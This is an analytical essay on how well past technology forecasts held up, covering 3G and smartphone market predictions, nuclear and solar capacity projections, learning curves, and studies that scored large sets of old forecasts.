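Observers treated the bids as evidence of what 3G was worth. Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong, which controlled one of the British winners, paid £4.38 billion for its licence and planned to spend another £5 billion on a network. The South China Morning Post's *Ringing tills* took this as proof that the business was lucrative. But prices varied too much between countries to reflect any settled view of 3G's value. Klemperer's *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (2001) found that governments raised anything from €20 a head in Switzerland to €650 in Britain for licences of similar value. It attributes much of the difference to auction rules that let companies collude or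 discouraged newcomers from bidding.

Bidders for the 3G licences did not know what they would be selling. In September 2001, Binmore and Klemperer wrote that it was still uncertain how 3G would work and what its final products would be. They defended the auction anyway, comparing the purchase of a licence to a bet on a new drug or aircraft, whose success only time could show.

### WAP pages, text messages and i-mode

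In 2000, Europeans could try a form of mobile internet through the Wireless Application Protocol (WAP), a standard for displaying simplified web pages on a phone. Users had to wait for the phone to dial in, paid by the minute, and could read only a few lines of text at a time from sites rewritten for WAP. The Register called it a disaster in July 2001.

Text messaging, which operators had barely promoted, took off in the same months. British users sent 159 million texts in the second quarter of 1999 and 1.42 billion a year later. Odlyzko argued in *Content is Not King*, in early 2001, that this should have surprised nobody, because people had always paid far more to communicate with each other than for professionally produced material. In 1832, newspapers made up as much as 95% of the weight of American mail but brought in no more than 15% of postal revenue. Odlyzko predicted that 3G networks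 would mainly carry more voice calls, whatever their owners intended. The average British mobile phone was used for about four minutes a day, against 22 minutes of voice calls on each wired phone, so mobile calling had plenty of room to grow.

In Japan, however, the mobile internet was already popular. NTT DoCoMo, the largest Japanese operator, launched a service called i-mode in February 1999 and had about 30 million subscribers within three years. Its network was no faster than those in Europe, but the phone was always connected, and customers paid a small monthly fee plus a charge for the data they received rather than for connection time. Outside companies could build i-mode sites easily because the pages used a simplified version of HTML. DoCoMo collected the sites' subscription fees through the phone bill and kept only 9%, which gave thousands of companies a reason to take part.

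The European forecast of mobile internet use was not absurd, and slow networks cannot fully explain why WAP failed. But much of the data i-mode customers paid for was messages, and Odlyzko cites reports that their spending on voice calls rose by as much as they spent on data.

DoCoMo could not repeat its success abroad. Several European operators licensed i-mode from 2002 but attracted few customers. DoCoMo also bought stakes in foreign operators. It paid £1.2 billion in 2000 for a fifth of Hutchison's British 3G company and sold the stake back in 2004 for £120 million.

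### Late launches and write-offs

Hutchison's British network, called 3, opened in March 2003 with video calls as its main attraction. Customers showed little interest in them, and 3 grew by selling ordinary calls more cheaply than its rivals, much as Odlyzko had predicted. The established British operators did not sell 3G phones to the general public in earnest until late 2004. In the United States, AT&T Wireless postponed its 3G launch to the end of 2004 and cut it from 13 cities to four.

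Each year of waiting cost the British licence holders more than £2 billion, at a discount rate of 10%. In July 2002 the Spanish operator Telefónica wrote off €4.9 billion and suspended its 3G ventures in Germany, Italy, Austria and Switzerland. The German company MobilCom handed its €8.4 billion licence back to the regulator in 2003 without opening a network. mmO2, formerly British Telecom's mobile business, lost about £10 billion in the year to March 2003, mostly because it wrote down the value of its licences and of companies it had bought.

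Revenue from data grew slowly at first. In October 2003, Techdirt's *The Killer App For Wireless?* noted that voice was still the main source of money and that 3G data had caught on only in Korea. American wireless data revenue did not reach the $10 billion Eager had forecast until 2006, six years late, and much of it came from texts. By then forecasters had a few years of sales to work from, and did better. *Bye bye fixed line* (2008) quotes a trade association's forecast that data would bring in 35% of American operators' service revenue by 2011. The share was already 31% in 2010. According to Odlyzko, operators worldwide still earned most of their money from voice at the end of 2012, with texting second.

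The sceptics were right for about a decade, long enough to matter to the companies that had bought licences in 2000. But some of them, like Clifford Stoll on online shopping, mistook the limits of existing equipment for permanent facts about what people wanted. Odlyzko wrote in *Talk, Talk, Talk* that people did not want their phones to entertain them, yet by 2015 video accounted for around half of all mobile data traffic.

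### Predictions about the iPhone

People predicted a pocket computer that could send and receive data years before anyone built a popular one. In 1992 Andy Grove, the head of the chipmaker Intel, called a wireless communicator in every pocket "a pipe dream driven by greed", according to *10 really bad business / tech predictions* (Phan, 2022). A year later James Barksdale, a senior executive at McCaw's company, told the Los Angeles Times that handheld data devices "will be exploding". Barksdale was right about direction, but most of these products disappointed for about fifteen years, and an investor who followed Grove would have avoided them.

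The technology columnist David Pogue wrote in 2006 that Apple would "probably never" make a phone. American operators insisted on controlling the software of every phone they sold, and Pogue could not imagine Apple accepting that. In Scientific American's *Use It Better*, he maintains that his reasoning was right even though his prediction was wrong. Apple did refuse the operators' terms, but Pogue had not considered that it might negotiate different ones. Apple persuaded one operator, Cingular, to give up control in exchange for the exclusive right to sell the phone.

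Steve Ballmer, the head of Microsoft, said in 2007 that there was "no chance" of the iPhone gaining significant market share. In the part of the remark that people usually leave out, he said that Apple might make a lot of money but would get perhaps 2% or 3% of the 1.3 billion phones sold each year, and that he would prefer to have Microsoft's software on 60% to 80% of them. The iPhone's share of all phones was still just under 3% in 2010. By 2015 it was about 12%, and the investment bank Canaccord Genuity estimated that Apple was earning around 90% of the industry's smartphone profits.

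Microsoft's Steve Ballmer was nearly right about how the smartphone market would divide. One company did end up supplying the software for about 80% of smartphones, but it was Google, which gave Android to manufacturers free and made its money from advertising, while Microsoft charged for Windows. Ballmer later said his mistake was overlooking that operators would subsidise the iPhone and recover the cost through monthly bills.

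### Which system would win

Research firms published precise forecasts of which operating systems smartphones would use. The main contenders were Symbian (which ran on most of Nokia's smartphones), Android, and the systems of Apple, Microsoft and BlackBerry. The table shows forecasts by two of the largest firms, Gartner and IDC, as shares of smartphones sold.

| System | Gartner, Oct 2009, for 2012 | Gartner, Sept 2010, for 2014 | IDC, March 2011, for 2015 | Gartner, April 2011, for 2015 | Actual share, 2015 |
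|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbian | 39% | 30% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Android | 15% | 30% | 45% | 49% | about 81% |
| iPhone | 14% | 15% | 15% | 17% | about 16% |
| Windows | 13% | 4% | 21% | 20% | about 2% |
| BlackBerry | 13% | 12% | 14% | 11% | under 1% |

In September 2010 Gartner expected Android to catch up with Symbian in 2014. According to Canalys, another research firm, Android had overtaken Symbian by the end of 2010. In 2009 Gartner had forecast a 39% share for Symbian in 2012, but the actual share that year was about 3%.

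In February 2011 Nokia announced that it would replace Symbian with Microsoft's Windows Phone. Both research firms promptly cut their forecasts of Symbian's future market share to almost nothing and raised those for Windows to about a fifth. They evidently assumed that many of Nokia's customers would stay with Nokia whatever software it used, but most bought Android phones.

The forecasts for the iPhone were very accurate, and Gartner's 2011 forecast of 1.1 billion total smartphone sales in 2015 was only about a quarter too low. So the forecasters predicted direction and size reasonably well over four years. Almost all of their error came from dividing up the sales that Apple did not get. Most of those went to Android because developers write apps for the system with the most users, and users choose the system with the most apps. This loop is difficult to forecast from past sales. It can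 quickly widen a small lead, and a company in third place may never catch up, however good its phones are.

### Nokia and BlackBerry

Nokia, the Finnish company that sold about 40% of the world's phones in 2008, foresaw most of what smartphones would do. It sold a phone with email and web access in 1996 and one with a touchscreen in 2004. It also understood that software would matter and helped found Symbian in 1998, partly to keep Microsoft from dominating phones as it dominated personal computers. In 2007 Nokia agreed to pay $8.1 billion for the digital map company Navteq because it expected people to use their phones for navigation.

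But Symbian was designed for phones with little memory and physical buttons. Nokia's engineers struggled to adapt it to large touchscreens, and outside developers found it hard to write for, especially since Nokia's many models worked differently. The problem was easy to miss because Nokia's smartphone sales were still rising, from 68 million in 2009 to about 100 million in 2010, even as it lost market share to companies that were growing faster. In 2013 Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft for €5.4 billion, including a licence to its patents. Microsoft wrote off $7.6 billion on the purchase in 2015.

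The Canadian company Research In Motion, later renamed BlackBerry, was right that people would want email wherever they went. From 1999 it sold devices with small keyboards that delivered messages almost at once. The devices used very little data because the company's engineers believed radio capacity would always be scarce. Capacity did prove scarce after the iPhone arrived, when its users overloaded AT&T's network in several American cities. But customers put up with the slow connections, and operators spent billions on extra capacity, so using little data stopped being much of an advantage.

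BlackBerry's revenue kept rising for four years after the iPhone appeared, reaching almost $20 billion in the year to February 2011, but four years later it had fallen to $3.3 billion. The company also launched one of the first popular messaging services for phones, BlackBerry Messenger, in 2005. It kept the service exclusive to its own phones until 2013 to sell more of them, and by then hundreds of millions of people were using WhatsApp, which worked on almost any smartphone.

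### What people used phones for, and who got paid

In 1984 *Fortune* expected mobile phones to connect to computers and fetch share prices and sales orders. *When cell phones were a "hot new industry"* (Yuan and Pressman, 2020) points out that the magazine imagined the results coming out of a printer or fax machine. Operators in 2000 similarly foresaw many of the services that people would use, but wrongly assumed that customers would buy them from the phone company, as they bought calls.

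Apple did not foresee how people would use the iPhone either. At first it allowed no apps from other companies and told developers to make websites instead. It opened its App Store in July 2008 and took 30% of sales, more than three times DoCoMo's share of i-mode fees. Customers spent over $20 billion there in 2015, and Apple kept roughly $6 billion of it.

Many of the most popular services were free to users. In 2009 Google added free spoken driving directions to its maps, and shares of companies that sold navigation devices fell sharply the same day. Nokia sold its map business in 2015 for €2.8 billion, about half of what it had paid for Navteq alone. Facebook told investors in early 2012 that it earned no meaningful revenue from mobile phones, but in 2015 it took in about $13 billion from mobile advertising.

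Messaging apps hurt the operators most directly, because texts had been very profitable. Odlyzko roughly estimates that customers paid about $1,000 per megabyte for texts, $1 for mobile calls and one cent for internet access at home. A megabyte is about 7,100 texts at the maximum length of 140 bytes, so $1,000 per megabyte is about 14 cents per text. WhatsApp sent messages over the internet connection its users already paid for, at practically no extra cost. By January 2015 its users were sending about 30 billion messages a day, compared with about 20 billion ordinary texts worldwide. A year earlier, Facebook had agreed to buy WhatsApp, which then had about 55 employees, for $19 billion.

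Operators still collected far more money than the app stores did. American wireless revenue rose from $102 billion in 2004 to $170 billion in 2011, while the share operators spent on equipment and other long-lived assets fell from 27% to 15%. They earned this revenue mostly by selling connections, the business many had hoped to move beyond when they bid for the licences.

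## Two test cases: nuclear power fell short and solar power came early

In 1975, analysts writing for the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear power in 2000, but it had about 350. In 2012, the separate International Energy Agency projected just over 600 gigawatts of solar power for 2035, but the world passed that figure in about 2019.

Railways, electricity, the internet and mobile phones all succeeded, so they can't show what a failing forecast looks like beforehand. Nuclear power, which fell short, and solar power, which came early, help test whether people at the time could have told a sound forecast from a bad one, though they don't give a success rate either.

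### Forecasts of nuclear capacity in 2000

In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, told President Kennedy that reactors would generate half of America's electricity by the end of the century. In 2000 they generated 20%. Later forecasts were for capacity, the most that power stations can generate at any one time. A large reactor has a capacity of about one gigawatt (GW).

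| Forecast for 2000 | Made in | Forecast (GW) | Actual (GW) | Actual as % of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (AEC) | 1972 | 825–1,500 | 98 | 7%–12% |
| United States (AEC) | 1974 | 850–1,400 | 98 | 7%–12% |
| World (AEC) | 1974 | 2,450–3,950 | 350 | 9%–14% |
| World (Atomic Energy Agency) | 1975 | 3,600, at most 5,300 | 350 | 7%–10% |
| World (Atomic Energy Agency) | 1980 | 1,030–1,650 | 350 | 21%–34% |

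Goodman and Krymm made the 1975 forecast in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*. It looked plausible because world nuclear capacity had grown by 29% a year over the previous decade, and reaching 3,600 GW required only 16% a year.

Goodman and Krymm overestimated both the world's total electric capacity and nuclear power's share of it, and the two errors multiplied. They expected nuclear power to make up close to 40% of capacity, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. The actual total in 2000 was about 3,500 GW, less than they expected from nuclear power alone, and nuclear's share was 10%. Correcting only the total would have lowered their nuclear forecast to about 1,400 GW, and correcting only the share would have lowered it to 900 GW.

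Nuclear power did spread, and it supplied about 17% of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s, so this was mainly an error of size. The forecast for breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use, was wrong about direction. Goodman and Krymm expected 856 GW of them outside the communist countries by 2000, but the whole world had less than 1 GW in operation. Breeders made sense if uranium was about to run short, but uranium stayed cheap with only a tenth as many reactors as expected.

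Later forecasts were much lower, but still too high. *Nuclear power worldwide* (2007) gives the International Atomic Energy Agency's projections for 2030 as 447 GW to 679 GW. The low figure counted only reactors already under construction or firmly planned. The world had 377 GW at the end of 2024, according to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* (2025), and about 64 GW under construction. If all of that opens by 2030 and no reactor closes, the total will be 441 GW.

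### "Too cheap to meter"

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter", a phrase critics often use to sum up the early promises of nuclear power. A few days later, reporters asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he repeated the prediction. Defenders of the industry later said he had meant fusion, on which the AEC had a secret programme. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers.

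But Strauss had told his audience that he was speaking for himself, and the power industry disliked the phrase. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth" because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The phrase is therefore poor evidence of what informed people expected. The AEC's capacity forecasts are better evidence, since utilities backed them with orders. By the end of 1974 American utilities had reactors totalling 232 GW in operation, under construction or on order, although they later cancelled around half of them.

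### Why nuclear power fell short

Reactor fuel is cheap and reactors are expensive. Construction typically accounted for 60% to 70% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so the case for nuclear power depended on forecasting construction costs correctly. Gielecki and Hewlett, in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 review by the government's energy statistics agency, give figures for 75 American plants. These are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity, before interest:

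| Construction began | First estimate | Estimate when half built | Actual cost | Actual cost ÷ first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 298 | 414 | 623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 361 | 552 | 1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 404 | 683 | 1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 594 | 824 | 1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 615 | 1,132 | 2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 794 | 1,065 | 2,132 | 2.7 |

Utilities kept raising their initial cost estimates, but actual costs rose too. Manufacturers had moved on to large reactors before anyone had much experience with smaller ones. Most American plants were also custom designs, so what builders learned at one site often didn't help at the next.

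Interest made the overruns worse. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion, which the utility borrows in equal instalments at the end of each year of construction. If construction takes five years and the interest rate is 7%, interest adds about $150 million by the time the plant opens. If it takes ten years at 12%, interest adds about $750 million. American utilities faced roughly this change during the 1970s, on plants that were also costing three times the first estimate.

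Growth in demand for electricity also slowed. American demand grew by 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 2.9% a year from 1974 to 1993. Over twenty years, the first rate multiplies demand by 4.9 and the second by 1.8, so utilities needed far fewer new power stations of any kind. Higher energy prices led customers to use less energy, even though the rise in oil prices in 1973 and 1974 had seemed to make the case for nuclear power overwhelming by making its main competing fuel much more expensive. Utilities responded by delaying plants they had already started, while interest on those plants kept accumulating.

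These problems combined in Washington State, where a group of public utilities called the Washington Public Power Supply System began building five reactors in the 1970s to meet forecasts of fast-growing demand. It finished one, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest bond default by an American public body.

Regulators tightened their rules after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, and much more after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. They required new equipment and procedures in both finished plants and those under construction. Gielecki and Hewlett report that a typical plant employed about 150 people in 1977 and over 1,000 in 1990. In 1985, running a nuclear plant cost 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 3.6 cents for a plant burning fossil fuel. By 1992 both cost about 2.3 cents, mainly because fossil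 fuels had become cheaper, so a new reactor no longer offered savings that could repay its construction cost.

Reactor orders in the United States had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island and the much worse one at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, so the accidents cannot have started the decline. American utilities never completed any of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered none for about thirty years.

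### Whether people could have known by 1975

Some of the evidence was available in time, and it gave utilities good reason to doubt that costs were falling. Few of them, however, had seen enough finished plants to know how large the final overruns would be. By about 1972, plants begun in 1968 and 1969 were probably half built, and their owners had raised their cost estimates by 50 percent. General Electric and Westinghouse had also sold several early plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. In 1975 Irvin Bupp of Harvard and his colleagues published a statistical study showing that construction costs were still rising.

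The forecasts were also unstable. In 1962 the official forecast for American nuclear capacity in 1980 was 40 GW. It rose to 150 GW by 1970, then fell to 102 GW by 1974. Actual capacity that year was about 52 GW in 1980, so the earliest forecast was the closest. In 1967, when the AEC's forecasts were still rising, Resources' *Atomic power plants* noted that the top of each range tended to become the bottom of the next.

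Goodman and Krymm knew about most of the dangers. They reproduced these changing forecasts, listed high interest rates, licensing and public opposition as possible obstacles, and warned that forecasts based purely on economic comparisons had proved unreliable. Yet their range started at 3,600 GW, and for the upper case they assumed that the obstacles specific to nuclear power would disappear within ten years.

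Electrification differed from nuclear power in ways that people could see at the time. Factory owners could try electric motors on a few machines, while a utility trying nuclear power had to commit hundreds of millions of dollars for most of a decade. Motors also let factories rearrange their work and produce more. But electricity from a reactor is identical to electricity from coal, so nuclear power had to succeed on price or security of supply.

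France shows that the forecast could have been more accurate under other policies. A state-owned utility built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs, and they supplied more than three-quarters of the country's electricity in 2000. Goodman and Krymm had named France and Japan as countries likely to expand nuclear power quickly. An observer in 1975 could reasonably have expected nuclear power to grow quickly in some countries and disappoint in others, but I doubt anyone could have justified a forecast as low as 350 GW.

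### Solar projections and what happened

Solar power succeeded because of its price. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises industrialised countries, publishes a yearly *World Energy Outlook* that governments and companies use as a standard reference. The report's main scenario always correctly predicted that solar power would grow. The table compares four editions with what happened, using figures from trade press articles such as pv magazine's *IEA renewables to rival coal by 2035* and PV Tech's *Solar and wind to help renewables to world energy top slot*. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

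| Edition | Projection | Year reached | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW in 2024 | 2015 | 9 |
| 2011 | 740 TWh generated in 2035 | 2020 | 15 |
| 2012 | Just over 600 GW in 2035 | about 2019 | 16 |
| 2014 | 930 GW in 2040 | about 2021 | 19 |

By the end of 2025 the world had about 2,800 GW of solar capacity, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Solar generated about 2,800 TWh that year, over 8% of all electricity and roughly as much as nuclear power. It needs far more capacity than nuclear to generate the same amount because panels produce nothing at night and little in dull weather.

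The IEA repeated this mistake in edition after edition. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* notes that the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, but then projected that yearly installations would stay about level. The 2015 edition assumed an average of about 34 GW a year, when the industry expected to install at least 50 GW that year. The 2018 edition projected that yearly installations would fall to 90 GW by 2035, but they were 605 GW in 2025.

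According to the German broadcaster DW, the IEA says critics misunderstand the *Outlook*, which presents scenarios rather than forecasts. The main scenario showed what would follow from policies that governments had adopted or announced, and governments later did more. This is a fair point about the *Outlook*, but the IEA also published five-year market forecasts. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* found that the 2013 to 2016 editions also projected little growth in yearly installations of renewable power, while installations kept climbing.

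The IEA was not unusually hostile to solar power. Even the environmental group Greenpeace projected too little, as Creutzig (2017) shows in *Guest Post*. In 2019 the research firm Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to level off at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, but the industry installed about 135 GW in 2020, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

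Solar power came early only compared with forecasts made this century. In 1979 President Carter set a goal of getting 20% of America's energy from the sun and other renewable sources by 2000, but the actual share was about 6%.

The newest projections again show level annual additions, though at a much higher figure. In November 2026 the IEA forecast 3,600 GW of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031, according to *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). That averages 600 GW a year if the forecast covers six full years. This time a level forecast may be right. The trade association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW of installations in 2025 and expected 612 GW in 2026, which would be the first fall in over 20 years, according to *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (pv magazine, 2026). The association attributed the fall to policy changes in China and expected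 growth everywhere else.

### Learning curves

A learning curve describes how a product's cost falls as its makers gain experience. The American engineer Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. In general, if a product costs C₀ when makers have produced x₀ units in total, its cost at x units is

C = C₀ × (x / x₀)^(−b)

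Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Creutzig puts the fall for solar modules, the finished panels, at about 23% per doubling, so b is about 0.38. Suppose modules cost $1.00 a watt when the industry has made 100 GW. They then cost $0.77 at 200 GW, $0.59 at 400 GW and $0.46 at 800 GW. Each 23% cut requires twice as much new production as the one before.

The curve gives no dates, so a forecaster also has to estimate how fast production will grow. From 1998 to 2010, solar capacity grew by an average of 38% a year, by Creutzig's figures. At that rate, capacity doubles about every 26 months and costs fall by 11% a year. If the world instead has 180 GW and adds only 34 GW a year, as in the IEA's 2015 scenario, the first doubling takes more than five years and the next more than ten, so costs soon fall by only 2% or 3% a year. A forecaster who assumes constant annual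 sales will therefore expect costs to level off, which makes the sales assumption look reasonable.

The expected cost of subsidies strengthened this assumption. The IEA (2012) calculated that renewable energy subsidies would have to rise from $88 billion in 2011 to almost $240 billion in 2035 for even the growth it projected. If solar power always needed subsidies, governments' willingness to pay would limit how far it could spread. But subsidies in Germany and elsewhere increased production, which cut costs until solar could compete unsubsidized in many places. The IEA could have foreseen this, since it had published a book on learning curves for energy technologies in 2000.

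Several studies have tested such curves by making forecasts from only the data available at a past date and comparing them with later costs. Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues did this in 2013 for 62 technologies and six formulas. Wright's formula did best, slightly ahead of one in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. The two are hard to tell apart because production often grows at a steady rate. That also makes it hard to know how much of the fall in cost comes from experience, since lower costs increase production too.

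In 2016 Farmer and François Lafond used data on 53 technologies to estimate how quickly the errors in such forecasts grow the further ahead the forecasts reach. Forecasters can use this estimate to give a range of likely costs instead of a single figure. But they left out technologies that showed no clear improvement, so Farmer and Lafond's results apply to technologies whose costs are already falling. Nuclear power shows that experience does not always make a technology cheaper.

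The simple curves did better than more elaborate energy models in one comparison. Rupert Way, Farmer and colleagues reported in 2022 that 2,905 model projections had the cost of solar systems falling by an average of 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020, and none by more than 6%. The actual fall was about 15% a year, which reduced the cost by about 80% over the decade, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. Jing Meng and colleagues found in 2021 that forecasts based on past cost data had also been more accurate than experts' estimates for several energy technologies, although both methods had generally been too pessimistic.

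### The companies that made the panels

Many investors foresaw solar power's growth far better than the IEA did and still lost their money. Solyndra, a Californian company, made tube-shaped modules that didn't need the purified silicon used in ordinary panels. This looked like a large advantage in 2008, when a shortage had pushed the price of silicon above $400 a kilogram. Then new silicon factories opened, and by the end of 2011 the price was around $30. Solyndra could not match the falling price of ordinary panels and went bankrupt in September 2011. It had raised about $1 billion from private investors and borrowed $528 million with a government guarantee.

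The market leaders did no better. Germany's Q-Cells was the world's largest maker of solar cells in 2008. Its shares fell from almost €100 at the end of 2007 to less than €1 four years later, while yearly solar installations worldwide grew about tenfold. It filed for insolvency in April 2012, and the South Korean group Hanwha bought most of the business.

Suntech, a Chinese company with lower costs than Q-Cells, became the largest maker of modules. But it had borrowed heavily to expand, and in 2006 it had signed a ten-year contract for silicon wafers, two years before silicon prices collapsed. In March 2013 it failed to repay $541 million of bonds, and its main Chinese subsidiary entered bankruptcy. Its shares, which had cost nearly $90 at the end of 2007, were worth less than $1.

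The learning curve applies to the industry as a whole, and no single manufacturer could keep the benefit. Companies could buy similar machines from the same suppliers, and customers saw little difference between brands of panel. When costs fell, competition forced manufacturers to pass most of the savings on to buyers.

The Chinese companies that replaced Suntech had the same problem on a much larger scale. By 2024 the world's factories could make around twice as many modules as customers were installing, and prices had fallen to about 10 cents a watt, often less than the modules cost to make. JinkoSolar, the largest manufacturer, sold about 93 GW of modules that year, more than the whole world installed in 2016, but its profit was only about 0.1% of its revenue. Its rival LONGi lost 8.6 billion yuan, or about $1.2 billion.

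The American manufacturer First Solar earned about $1.3 billion that year, helped by tariffs on its Asian competitors and tax credits for making panels in the United States. It had also been a favourite of investors in 2008, when its shares peaked at more than $300. At the end of 2024 they traded at about $176.

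## Studies that score large sets of technology forecasts

Researchers have scored several long lists of old forecasts, and the share that came true ranges from 14% to more than 80%. Much of that range comes from differences in how they defined success. Scoring a whole list avoids the main weakness of famous cases, because its writers did not know which technologies would succeed. Wherever researchers compared fields, forecasts about computing and communications did better than most others.

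### One hundred forecasts from 1967

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). They graded each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant one that still might. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better.

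About 45% of the forecasts passed. The share was about 80% in computing and communications, and 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. The highest grades went to forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication, satellite broadcasts to homes and "pervasive business use of computers". Human hibernation for months at a time and mining with nuclear explosives got some of the lowest grades.

Albright's explanation is that computers had been getting steadily better and cheaper for years by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend, as they later could with learning curves for solar panels. The wording probably helped too, because "pervasive" has no numerical threshold and almost any expert looking at an office in 2000 would have marked that forecast correct.

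It is harder to say whether 45% is a good score. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. They also printed a list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. Each innovation on the main list should therefore have had a better than 83% chance, and by that standard they were hugely overconfident. This counts against the charitable reading that Muehlhauser (2016) considered in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, that they merely thought each innovation had a good chance. Muehlhauser also points out that nobody asked other experts about the same 100 innovations in 1967, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener did better than their contemporaries would have.

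The experts disagreed a lot about individual forecasts, but when the futurist Andy Hines regraded all 100 for his blog, Hinesight, he tried to grade strictly and got a similar overall score.

### Forecasts that had to come true on time

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested timing more strictly. It counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, had to come true between 1997 and 2003. The sample was about 300 technology forecasts, collected for the US Defense Department. The success rate was 38% to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer-range forecasts.

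They also found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, while forecasts based on quantitative methods, such as trend lines, had the most accurate dates.

Mullins, a member of the team, then repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same 30% rule to forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts looked at least ten years ahead and covered subjects from technology to population. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded, more than double the earlier rate for long horizons. *The Year 2000* was one of the documents, and 12 of its 32 forecasts succeeded.

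The widely quoted 14% for long-range forecasts therefore depends heavily on which documents are scored. Open Philanthropy chose these documents partly for their analytical rigour. Mullins could also check only 435 of the 761 usable forecasts, and the rest may have given a different result.

Accuracy did not fall at longer horizons in the new sample either. Across all subjects, 34% of ten-year forecasts succeeded, as did 33% of those for 11 to 20 years and 36% of those for more than 20 years. But the 30% rule allows a bigger error at a longer horizon, three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year forecast, so the success rate would stay flat if timing errors grew in proportion to the horizon. An investor would not call a forecast a success if the technology arrived nine years late, because at a discount rate of 10% the delay destroys 58% of the value.

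Mullins calculated that someone picking dates at random would have succeeded 21% of the time. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the work, did not find this comparison convincing. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* suggests more demanding comparisons, such as a simple extension of the past trend or a poll of educated people at the time, but hardly any old forecasts come with either.

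The comparison between methods is also weak. Quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time and expert opinion only 16%, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single study that RAND published in 1964. Some of them were too vague to judge when they came true, such as one that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use by 1988. Another predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although they had used the bazooka since 1942.

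### Forecasts that only needed a system to exist

The most encouraging scores are for forecasts of military technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 forecasts for 2020 (a few for 2025) from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Of the 38 forecasts about information technology, 36 were rated at least half true, compared with 30 of the 43 about physical effects, such as weapons, armour and vehicles.

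| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, for 2000 | Average expert grade of "good" or better | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38%–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | More than 10 years ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 128 on technology, 10 or more years ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 37% |
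| Kott and Perconti | 38 on information technology | System exists, at least half as described | 95% |
| Kott and Perconti | 43 on physical effects | System exists, at least half as described | 70% |

Kott and Perconti's test was much easier to pass. They counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested a working system, offered one for sale, or put one into use, even experimentally. A forecast made in 1996 for 2020 would pass even if the system appeared in 2001, whereas the 30% rule would require it to appear between about 2013 and 2027.

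They also did not require anyone to adopt the technology, because armies often wait for a war before buying new equipment, and a technology forecaster shouldn't have to predict wars. That is sensible, but it means the scoring ignores how widely a technology was forecast to be used. Breeder reactors would have passed this test in 2000 because a few were running, although they provided almost none of the capacity forecast for them.

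Accepting half-true forecasts raised the score further. The forecast that combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, for example, passed because most of the scientists gave it 0.5. If a pass requires more than 0.5, the scores fall to 32 of 38 for information technology and 27 of 43 for physical effects. Kott and Perconti also judged that 72 of the 81 forecasts, or 89%, had at least pointed to a line of research that was still active and making progress. This test comes close to measuring direction alone, and it gives the highest score.

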